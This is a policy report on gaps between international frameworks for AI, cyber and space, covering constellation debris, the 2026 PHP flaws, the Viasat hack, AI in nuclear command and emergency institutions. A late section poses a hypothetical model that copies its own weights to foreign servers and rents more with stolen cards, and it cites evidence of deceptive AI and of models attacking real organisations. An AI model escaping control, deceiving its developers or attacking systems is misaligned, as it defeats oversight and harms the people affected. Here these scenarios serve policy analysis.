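Hugh Lewis, a debris researcher at the University of Birmingham, adapted this method to constellations whose satellites can move to avoid collisions. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) models each constellation alone in an otherwise empty orbit and calculates two size thresholds. Above the "unstable" threshold, the number of fragments tends to grow until it levels off. Above the "runaway" threshold, it grows without limit, given unlimited time.

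His assumptions are mostly generous to the companies. Working satellites avoid 99 per cent of the collisions they would otherwise have, and only one satellite in a hundred fails. Each works for five years, then either steers itself down while still avoiding collisions or moves to an orbit where it can no longer avoid them and from which it falls within five years. The model also includes satellites climbing to the constellation and descending from it, because a constellation that replaces its satellites every five years always has many in transit.

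Lewis assessed sixteen constellations, and nine exceeded at least one of two thresholds under reasonable assumptions about their satellites. Six may exceed the runaway threshold, including Starmind and China's Guowang internet constellation, which would have 12,992 satellites. Starmind exceeds it whether its satellites weigh 575 kg, like today's Starlinks, or 3,000 kg, as SpaceX now plans. Some other results depend more on the assumptions. For example, the Canadian company Telesat's constellation drops below both thresholds if its satellites work for eight years instead of five, because fewer are then in transit.

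The number of satellites is a poor guide to the danger. Eutelsat Next, with 528 satellites, exceeds the unstable threshold, while 15,000 Starlink satellites for mobile phones exceed neither threshold. Limits for each altitude, adjusted for satellite size and reliability, would therefore make more sense than a worldwide cap on the number of satellites.

The model doesn't predict when a collision will happen. It may overstate the risk from SpaceX's satellites in one respect, because few Starlink failures so far have stopped a satellite from steering or leaving orbit. But it leaves out existing debris and every other constellation, which makes the critical sizes look larger than they are. Lewis's results are a good reason for a regulator to require SpaceX to show that Starmind wouldn't ruin its orbits, though they don't prove that it would.

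### The queue for orbital data centres

By Lewis's count, the FCC received applications for more than 1.2 million satellites in the first seven months of 2026. Most were for orbital data centres, which companies want because solar panels in the right orbit can get almost constant sunlight. The best orbits for this roughly follow the line between day and night, so several companies want to use the same ones. The Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation cited by Smith, lists nine companies that plan orbital data centres. Five of them are American and will need FCC approval.

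| Constellation | Satellites planned | Status at the FCC | Result in Lewis's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | 1,000,000 | Approved in November 2026 | Above the runaway threshold |
| Starcloud | 87,996 | Pending | Above the runaway threshold if its satellites are as large as Starlink's |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | Pending | Above the runaway threshold in its highest orbit |
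| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | 20,000 | Pending | Unstable with smaller satellites, runaway with larger ones |

Blue Origin's plan extends to 1,800 km, where there is almost no air to bring fragments down. Lewis assumed the company would put 300 satellites there, but the runaway threshold at that altitude is less than one.

These satellites would also be unusually large. A Starmind satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) points out that Cowboy Space's sketch implies about 4,800 square metres of solar panels on each satellite, more than twice the area on the International Space Station.

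SpaceX may never launch a million satellites. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, because SpaceX would need thousands of launches a year to meet its goals, and regulators have so far approved about 145 a year for Starship, its largest rocket. Canales once worked for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but Boley and colleagues also note that operators commonly apply for more orbits than they use.

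SpaceX must launch one of its planned million satellites by November 2033, 10 per cent by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Even 10 per cent would be 100,000 satellites, about six times as many as orbit the Earth today. SpaceX already has more than 11,000 in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*.

### Voluntary guidelines and national rules

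COPUOS, the UN's space committee, adopted debris guidelines in 2007. Under these, operators should drain fuel tanks and batteries that might explode, avoid releasing debris, limit the risk of collision, remove satellites from low orbits when their missions end, and not deliberately destroy satellites in ways that leave long-lived debris. In 2019 the committee added 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities, including national supervision, sharing orbital data and checking for collisions. Both sets are voluntary, and neither limits the size of a constellation.

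The 2007 guidelines don't set a deadline for removing dead satellites. The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a group of space agencies, recommends a limit of 25 years, which was chosen when there were far fewer satellites. For large constellations, it also recommends that operators successfully dispose of at least 99 per cent of their satellites.

Compliance has improved but is uneven. ESA reported in 2025 that about 90 per cent of rocket stages in low orbits met the 25-year limit and about 80 per cent would be gone within five years. Lewis notes that most satellites don't reach the 99 per cent success rate in his model. The large operators do better than most. By the figures he cites, about 1.3 per cent of Starlink satellites and 0.3 per cent of OneWeb's have failed.

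Some national rules are stricter. Since September 2024, the FCC has required satellites in low orbits to come down within five years of finishing their missions. The rule also covers foreign-licensed satellites whose operators want to serve American customers. In 2023 the FCC reached a $150,000 settlement with the television company Dish, which had left an old satellite too close to geostationary orbit. France has had binding debris rules since its space law of 2008, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU law that would also apply to foreign operators serving Europe.

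National rules work only if companies can't easily avoid them. The FCC refused to license four satellites made by the start-up Swarm because they might be too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian rocket in January 2018, and later agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty. The FCC could punish Swarm because it was an American company that needed more licences, but the FCC would have had little power over a company based in a country with lax rules.

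Even strict regulators tend to assess satellites one at a time. The FCC's usual standard requires a satellite's chance of hitting a large object to be below one in a thousand, and regulators treat this chance as zero while the satellite can manoeuvre. A million satellites that each only just met the standard could still be expected to have hundreds of collisions.

Regulators also have an incentive to be lenient. The country that licenses a constellation gets most of the jobs and tax revenue, while every country with satellites shares the risk. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, promoted Starmind and its rivals as a way to extend America's lead in AI. In July 2026 the FCC voted 3–0 to simplify satellite licensing, despite objections from the US House science committee, according to Akin Gump's *Space Law Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). A government that refused a large constellation might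 lose the industry to another country without making the orbit safer.

### Avoiding collisions without a traffic authority

No one directs satellites the way air traffic controllers direct aircraft. The US Space Force tracks objects with radar and telescopes and warns operators around the world about close approaches, and the EU and private companies run similar services. An operator that gets a warning estimates the probability of a collision. NASA recommends moving the satellite if the probability is above one in 10,000, and some constellation operators move theirs at much lower probabilities.

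If both satellites can move, their operators have to agree on which one will, because no binding rule gives either the right of way. In September 2019 ESA moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite after the estimated collision risk rose above one in a thousand. SpaceX had not responded to the later warnings, and blamed a fault in its paging system. In 2021 China complained to the UN that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that the risk had never been high enough to require an emergency warning.

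SpaceX has since automated the process, and its satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025. Automation can handle more manoeuvres than human operators could, but each one makes the satellite's position harder for others to predict. Two automated systems might move their satellites into each other's path if they don't exchange plans, and operators don't always exchange them. In December 2025 a newly launched Chinese satellite passed within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX said nobody had coordinated the launch with existing operators.

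Most existing cooperation is bilateral. In its reply to objections to Starmind, SpaceX (2026) promised to protect crewed spacecraft and science missions by coordinating directly with NASA under existing agreements. This is useful for NASA, but other countries' agencies would need their own agreements. The FCC's July reforms also require the operators it regulates to share tracking data (FCC, 2026). A worldwide duty to share planned manoeuvres would be a modest next step. It would help every operator, and states could adopt it without agreeing on how many satellites anyone may launch.

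### The Moon

The argument about use and appropriation also applies to mining the Moon. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, state that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around lunar operations, where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. The accords aren't legally binding. More than sixty countries have signed them, but China and Russia, which plan a lunar base together, have not.

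The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to setting up an international system to govern mining once it becomes feasible. It has fewer than twenty parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

Critics of the accords worry that a safety zone around the best ice deposit would in practice become a property claim. Supporters reply that rockets throw out dust and stones at high speed when they land, so some distance between sites is necessary. They are right about the danger, but a zone with no limit on its size or duration could keep rivals away from scarce ice long after the danger had passed.

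The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) has a working group drafting principles for the use of space resources and a separate team considering how countries can consult one another about lunar missions. Both groups are due to finish in 2027, and the committee makes decisions by consensus.

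## Which problems fall between the frameworks when the technologies combine?

The widest gap concerns AI in nuclear command, because the UN's talks on autonomous weapons cover only conventional weapons and its talks on AI cover only civilian uses. Some law nearly always applies to hacked satellites, AI-discovered software flaws and computers in orbit, but often no forum is responsible for applying it. Governments set up each forum for one technology and limited its mandate, partly to avoid duplication and partly to keep sensitive subjects out.

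| Forum | Subject | Outside its mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Global Mechanism | State behaviour in cyberspace | General governance of civilian AI |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Civilian AI | Military AI |
| CCW expert group | Autonomous conventional weapons | Nuclear weapons |
| COPUOS | Peaceful uses of space | Weapons in space |
| UN working group on an arms race in space | Threats to and from satellites | Everyday satellite traffic |
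| ITU | Radio frequencies and interference | Hacking that causes no radio interference |

### AI and cyber: the PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026, several European governments switched off public websites because of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch government shut down DigiD, the login system for its public services, and that the parliament's website also went offline. The country's cyber security centre took down its own site.

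A 2024 outside audit, paid for by Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency, had already led PHP's developers to one of the flaws. The security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

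AI tools made the danger clear. The security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the flaws and reported them all on 11 August 2026. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports PHP's development, spent ten weeks preparing a fix in secret with researchers and with companies that distribute the software.

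The secrecy broke down in the last two days. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. The foundation said the security company Chainguard then released software containing the fix before the agreed time, which let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

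The public fix came out early in the afternoon of 21 October, Greenwich time. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that attempts to exploit the flaws began on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the release. The foundation had examined several attack programs circulating on 20 October and found none that worked. A week later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls in a campaign against targets in four countries. Linking the hackers to China is a much weaker claim than legally attributing the campaign to the Chinese state.

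Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, concluded at the end of October that the mass hacking of websites many people feared had largely been averted. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the response had been an overreaction. The limited damage doesn't show that it was, because the shutdowns may have prevented worse. Many servers are also still exposed. PHP's developers no longer repair versions older than 8.2, and the security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix.

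The international bodies that helped were technical and mostly European. On the evening before the fix, CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, advised organisations to prepare to update at once and to consider disconnecting exposed systems until they could (CERT-EU, *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP*, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's cyber security agency, Europol and the network of national emergency teams issued a joint statement, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026). The Dutch cyber security centre received the first reports of successful hacks through its international network, but was still checking them on 22 October (Gore-Langton, *Cyber security centre warns PHP hacking situation could worsen*, 2026).

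The UN's Global Mechanism is the forum that could set rules for governments here, but it had no operational role. Its mandate is to discuss state behaviour, and the emergency fell between its July plenary and its December meetings. The researchers' actions were consistent with the UN norm on reporting flaws, but the norm doesn't settle who should learn about a flaw first. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. If a foreign software project shares a fix early with a Chinese distributor, it may also be telling the Chinese government about the flaw, and the norm doesn't address whether that is responsible.

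According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates are consistent with this claim, and defenders gained ten weeks from the discovery. But similar models can also help attackers. In July, states at the Global Mechanism had described AI as a force multiplier that automates the discovery of flaws, according to UNIDIR's summary of the plenary. They also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate AI talks in other UN processes.

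This request is reasonable for general questions about AI, such as bias or access to computing power. It makes less sense for governments' use of AI to hack foreign networks, because the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI have no military mandate. The Mechanism's thematic group on threats covers technological developments that affect critical infrastructure, so it could discuss AI-assisted hacking without a new mandate.

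However, better coordination between UN forums would not have fixed PHP in 2024. The foundation called the delay a structural failure and wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Germany paid for an audit that benefited every country, and no international arrangement requires the other beneficiaries to contribute.

### Cyber and space: the attack on Viasat

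On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They entered the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, but the satellite was undamaged.

The military effect is uncertain. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, and a senior Ukrainian cyber official first described a huge loss of communications but later said the military had relied mainly on other links. The effects on civilians outside Ukraine are better documented. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating power automatically. Thousands of households in France and elsewhere lost their internet connections. Viasat shipped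 nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and several allies publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. Russia has denied carrying out cyberattacks. The EU said the attack went against what all UN members, including Russia, expect of one another in cyberspace, but did not identify a legal rule Russia had broken. The accusation came with no separate penalty, though Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion. Viasat strengthened its network, and the EU later proposed cybersecurity rules for satellite operators.

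Space law is a poor fit for this attack. Most lawyers think the Liability Convention covers only physical damage. Under a broader reading, Russia could arguably be liable as a launching state even if someone else had hacked the network, because KA-SAT went up on a Russian rocket from Kazakhstan. A hacker's government that had no part in the launch would owe nothing under the convention.

The law of war is more relevant, because Russia and Ukraine were at war. A communications network that an army uses can be a military objective, but governments disagree about whether disabling a modem without physically destroying anything counts as an "attack". The ICRC thinks it can, while some governments require physical damage or injury. On the narrower reading, the proportionality calculation doesn't include the civilians who lost their connections.

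Germany could have argued separately that the operation violated its sovereignty, since it was not a party to the war and regards sovereignty as a rule that cyber operations can break. Its strongest evidence would have been the loss of remote control over the turbines. But no court had jurisdiction over such a claim without Russia's consent, and Germany is not known to have made one.

The ITU has been more useful against jamming. In 2024 its Radio Regulations Board considered complaints that signals from Russian territory were disrupting European satellites, found the interference unacceptable and called on Russia to stop. The board can't punish anyone, and complaints continued the following year, but it could examine technical evidence and reach a finding about a particular state. The ITU had no comparable role in the Viasat case because the hackers used the network's own management commands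 instead of jamming. Delegations at the Global Mechanism have since raised the risk of disruption to orbital infrastructure, as UNIDIR notes, but the Mechanism has no procedure for investigating an incident.

### AI and space: satellites that steer themselves

Large constellations increasingly rely on automated collision avoidance, according to Wang (2025) in *Space AI*. Many of these systems follow fixed rules, but an operator could train a model to plan manoeuvres across thousands of satellites.

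If such a model steered one satellite into another, the victim's state would have to prove that the launching state, or a person it is responsible for, was at fault. Software is not a person, so the claimant would need to find a human mistake in designing, testing or supervising the model. That may be possible if the operator ignored a known defect, but it would be much harder if two well-tested systems each made a sensible manoeuvre and the combination caused a collision.

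The 2019 COPUOS guidelines don't set a common standard for how these systems should exchange plans or yield to one another, and neither do AI laws. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for road traffic and electricity supply, but doesn't mention satellite steering. The problem is mostly about space traffic, and engineers could agree on a protocol for sharing manoeuvre plans without deciding what counts as AI. COPUOS or a standards body is therefore better suited to setting the standard than a general AI forum.

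### AI computing in orbit

Small AI computers are already in orbit. In May 2025 China launched twelve satellites designed to process data with AI, and that November the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia data-centre chip. American companies have filed plans for far larger systems, which raise the question of whose law governs a computer outside every country's territory.

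Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state that has a space object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and over any people aboard, while it is in space. A satellite on the US registry is therefore under US jurisdiction wherever it flies, much as a ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state. If several states took part in the launch, they choose one to register the satellite and can make separate agreements about jurisdiction.

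Jurisdiction lets a state apply its laws in orbit, but the state must still write those laws to cover activity there. In 1990, the US Congress did this for patents by providing that inventions made or used on US-registered spacecraft would generally count as made or used in the United States. The partners in the International Space Station similarly agreed to treat an invention made in a module as made in the territory of the partner that registered the module. An AI law that applies only to data centres "in" a country may not cover one in orbit, even if the country has jurisdiction over it.

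Most of the EU AI Act applies regardless of where the computer is. It covers developers that sell in the EU and some foreign companies whose systems produce output used there. If a hospital in Lyon used a diagnostic system running on a US-registered satellite, the Act would apply much as it would if the computer were in Texas. The Act's computing threshold for systemic risk also counts calculations wherever they happen.

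Rules that depend on where data or equipment is located are harder to apply in orbit. EU privacy law restricts transfers of personal data to a "third country", and orbit is not a country. Regulators would probably look at which company received the data and where it was based, but the wording leaves room for dispute. Under US export regulations, launching an item into space is not an export, so sending an advanced chip into orbit from Florida is treated differently from shipping it to a foreign data centre. This exception is sensible for ordinary satellites, but its drafters were almost certainly not considering orbital data centres that foreign customers could rent.

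Moving a data centre into orbit also changes how governments can enforce rules. A government can send inspectors to a data centre on its territory or cut off the electricity. It can't board a foreign satellite, but it can fine the operator's local subsidiary, ban the service or refuse to license the ground stations that connect it to customers. Those powers are considerable when a company wants to sell in the country, but weak if it trains a model in orbit for its own use. Other governments then depend on the state of registry to enforce the rules.

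A company might therefore look for a lenient state of registry, as shipowners do. It can't choose freely, because only a launching state can register a satellite under the Registration Convention, and the company's own state must still authorise and supervise its activities. If the company sold the satellite in orbit to a buyer whose state had no part in the launch, the buyer's state couldn't register it under the convention, and the seller's state would keep formal jurisdiction even though the buyer controlled the satellite.

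The registering government may also lack basic facts. Boley and colleagues found that a table SpaceX filed with the American regulator gave a total of one million satellites, although the rows added up to 1,198,120. A company that moves its computers from Texas to orbit still falls under American jurisdiction, so the United States can regulate it if it wants to. Other countries have the same difficulty with American data centres on the ground, except that satellites are harder to inspect.

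### AI and nuclear command

Nuclear command systems detect possible attacks, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. AI could help with each step, for example by sorting satellite images or finding errors in sensor data. The main public promises by governments concern who makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France stated that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first public commitment of the kind, but it was narrower than the 2022 statement because it did not mention the information on which the decision would be based.

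Neither statement is a treaty or defines human control. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles, estimates that the warning is 99 per cent reliable and recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide accepts the recommendation. A human has made the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, but has had little chance to check the system's output. The three Western governments' wording also covers detecting an attack, since that is critical to informing the decision. But those governments could say that an officer who glances at the system's output is "involved".

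In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. He doubted that the United States would begin a war with so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Petrov could overrule the system partly because he knew it was new and distrusted it. An officer who had watched a more accurate system perform well for years might be slower to object.

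The same case also supports using AI in early warning, since a better system might have recognised the reflections. A ban on all such uses could remove a safeguard. Promises about the final decision don't distinguish between these uses, set a minimum time for a human to consider a warning, or cover conventional weapons. An AI-guided conventional attack on satellites that warn of nuclear launches could look like preparation for a nuclear strike, even if the attacker had no such plan.

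Russia has made no comparable joint pledge. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system reportedly designed to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership, and outsiders don't know how much of it is automatic. Governments that have made such pledges offer no way to check them, because inspecting a nuclear command system would reveal how to attack it.

Governments have tried to bring the subject into wider forums. The United States included human control of nuclear decisions in the February 2023 draft of its political declaration on military AI, but omitted it from the version it opened to other governments that November. The 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul included similar wording in its blueprint, which China did not endorse. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More than a hundred states supported it, but the United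 States and Russia voted against it. The review meetings of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty could also discuss AI, but India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined that treaty, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

### Would fewer forums leave fewer gaps?

Critics of assigning these technologies to separate forums argue that attackers can combine them more easily than diplomats can merge the forums' mandates. Diplomats in each forum could assume that another forum is handling a problem such as AI-assisted hacking. A government that wants to avoid a subject can also say that it belongs in another forum, and small delegations can't follow every meeting to check whether it is being discussed there.

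Defenders of the existing frameworks reply that general international law, including the ban on the use of force, the rules on state responsibility and the law of war, applies whether an attack goes through a satellite, a software flaw or an AI model. Specialists also tend to do better technical work. Europe's emergency teams could respond to the PHP flaws within hours because they already knew one another and had a narrow job. A single forum for AI, cyber and space would bring together many of the same governments and disputes, probably under the same consensus rule, so a quarrel over weapons in orbit could hold up an agreement on software flaws.

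The defenders are mostly right about the first three combinations. Merging forums would not have paid PHP's developers, identified the Viasat hackers sooner or given Europe the power to inspect an American satellite. For these problems, governments need to clarify specific rules and give technical bodies the means to act. A short agreement on which forum handles AI-assisted state hacking would address the risk that everyone leaves it to someone else.

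The defence of existing frameworks is much weaker for nuclear command. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the law of war applies to nuclear weapons, but that law governs their use and sets no minimum time for a leader to question a machine's warning. The governments with nuclear weapons could agree on a minimum among themselves without a new institution. So far they have mostly promised that a human will make the final decision.

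## Could the existing institutions handle an emergency caused by advanced AI?

AI is improving much faster than diplomats can write agreements, so governments would probably have to handle an emergency with the institutions they already have. Those institutions could help if the government of the developer's country reported the emergency and wanted assistance. But they have no dependable way to make an unwilling government report an incident, admit inspectors or shut down a model.

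### How far AI moves during a diplomatic mandate

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a common measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. On mostly software tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update from the nonprofit evaluator METR.

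In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave their experts two years to write a text on autonomous weapons. Public AI models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow roughly 100-fold in those two years. Models in late 2028 would then complete tasks of about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

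This result depends heavily on the doubling time. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, it would grow less than sixteenfold in two years. Over the five-year cycle of the UN's cyber forum, the current trend would multiply the horizon by about 100,000, but that figure is better read as a reason to distrust long extrapolations than as a forecast.

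The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but that individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time horizon also marks the task length at which a model still fails half the time, and most of the tasks used to measure it have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and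 cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much. Breaking into a computer is a software task with a checkable result, so the time horizon is a better guide to how well AI can hack than to how well it can run a political campaign.

Diplomats don't have to update every rule at this pace. A duty to tell other countries that a model has escaped would mean the same in 2028 as it does now, while rules that name a specific capability or an amount of computing power will become outdated much faster.

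### Misuse, loss of control and a decisive lead

People who want governments to prepare for advanced AI usually worry about large-scale misuse, such as a small group using a model to design a pathogen or attack many power companies at once. They also worry about loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Finally, they fear that one state or company could gain such a lead that nobody else could resist its demands.

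The UN's scientific panel takes the first two dangers seriously. In July 2026 its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, warned that science could not rule out catastrophic harm, though he did not say it was likely. He cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said the harm could come from AI "on its own" or from malicious users, Xinhua reported.

The panel's figures on computing power, which put the United States far ahead of China, bear on whether anyone could gain a decisive lead. But a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead of rivals with similar hardware. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic in October 2026, and Newsroom America reported that the study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration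 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Much of this evidence was also open to several interpretations. A foreign government with no access would find it even harder to tell whether a company was pulling ahead.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think fears of an AI emergency are overstated. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that a capable model is not necessarily a powerful one. They would put most defences against misuse where attacks arrive, for example in email filters. President Trump has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

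Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against the idea of a decisive lead, because armies and economies need time to absorb an invention. It is weaker against misuse, since a criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. The evidence on loss of control is mixed. In the 2026 testing incidents, models attacked real organisations without anyone intending it, but this falls well short of a model escaping and resisting shutdown. A government that thinks such an escape unlikely may still want to know whom to call if it happened.

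### A model on other people's servers

Suppose a Californian developer discovers unauthorized copies of one of its AI models running on rented servers in Germany, Brazil and a third country that is on bad terms with the United States. Either a thief copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the model copied them itself while working as an agent. The copies are using stolen card details to rent more servers.

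| Question | Under national or EU law | Under international law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hear about it? | Regulators in California and the EU, but only in some circumstances | Nobody, unless a disputed general duty to warn applies |
| Who may inspect the servers? | Police in each host country | No inspectorate exists |
| Who can order a shutdown? | Each host government, on its own territory | The Security Council, if no permanent member vetoes the order |

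California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. On Monday the company doesn't yet know how the copies got out, so if nobody has been hurt, it may not have to report anything.

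The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers have five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside system. But the Act might not apply if the developer had not yet released the model in the EU, even if a copy were running in Frankfurt.

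All of these are duties a company owes to a regulator. No treaty on AI obliges the US government to tell Germany or Brazil once it hears of the escape. The best argument for such a duty comes from the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for not warning of mines it must have known about. Similarly, a government that knows a dangerous model has escaped should arguably warn the countries the model has reached. However, the United States doubts that international law imposes a duty of due diligence on states in cyberspace, and the mines were in Albania's own waters, whereas the copies have already left American territory. The United States would probably call Germany and Brazil anyway, because it would need their help, and the UN's directory of cyber contacts lists officials to call.

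German and Brazilian police could examine the servers under their own laws. The FBI could not do so on its own authority, but because renting servers with stolen cards is a crime, it could use the Budapest Convention's 24-hour network to ask both countries to preserve the data. No international agency has a right to inspect the servers. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter nuclear sites because states have signed agreements allowing it, but states have signed no similar agreements for data centres.

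The companies that own the servers could act fastest. Their contracts normally let them cut off a customer who pays with a stolen card, and they can do so without waiting for diplomatic talks. Removing every copy of the AI at about the same time would be harder, and any copy left running could spread again. Police have faced this problem with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took down the Emotet botnet in an operation coordinated through Europol and its sister agency Eurojust. The operation took about two years to prepare, and Emotet was back by November 2021.

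If the third country refused to help, the United States might break into the server and delete the copy. France and Germany would probably consider such an operation a violation of sovereignty. The United States could plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The plea fails if the act seriously harms an essential interest of the other state, or if the state making the plea helped cause the danger. The third country could argue that the United States helped cause the danger by supervising the developer badly.

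The Security Council has the strongest formal powers. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can identify a threat to the peace and order every member to act. In 2004 it required all states to adopt laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so a threat doesn't have to be military. The Council could therefore order all members to find and delete the copies.

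A permanent member that hosted the developer could veto that order, so the veto is most harmful when the host government is part of the problem. If the United States wanted the copies gone, it might propose the resolution itself, and the only danger would be a veto by another permanent member, perhaps on behalf of the third country. But if the US government wanted to protect the company, or its armed forces wanted to keep using the model, the United States could block any such measure. China could do the same for a Chinese developer. The General Assembly could then meet in an emergency session within 24 hours, but it could only make recommendations.

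### What happened with nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radioactive contamination that morning. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it took effect in October.

Chernobyl shows that states can write a treaty quickly after a disaster. It helped that the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985, and that the Soviet Union was under pressure to show it would cooperate. The treaty was also simple. If an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, the government responsible must immediately notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. That government doesn't have to report accidents with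 nuclear weapons, and it judges for itself whether a release is significant.

Japan was in contact with the IAEA from the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In April, however, South Korea complained that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released more than 11,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea. There was a worse failure in 2017, when no government reported an accident after instruments across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, that autumn. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most probably the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied any accident at Mayak, and no government has ever reported one. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, and the governments there knew about the release without Russia's help.

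### What happened with epidemics

China was slow to report SARS, a new respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) responded by rewriting the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state. A government must assess an unusual outbreak by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
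- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

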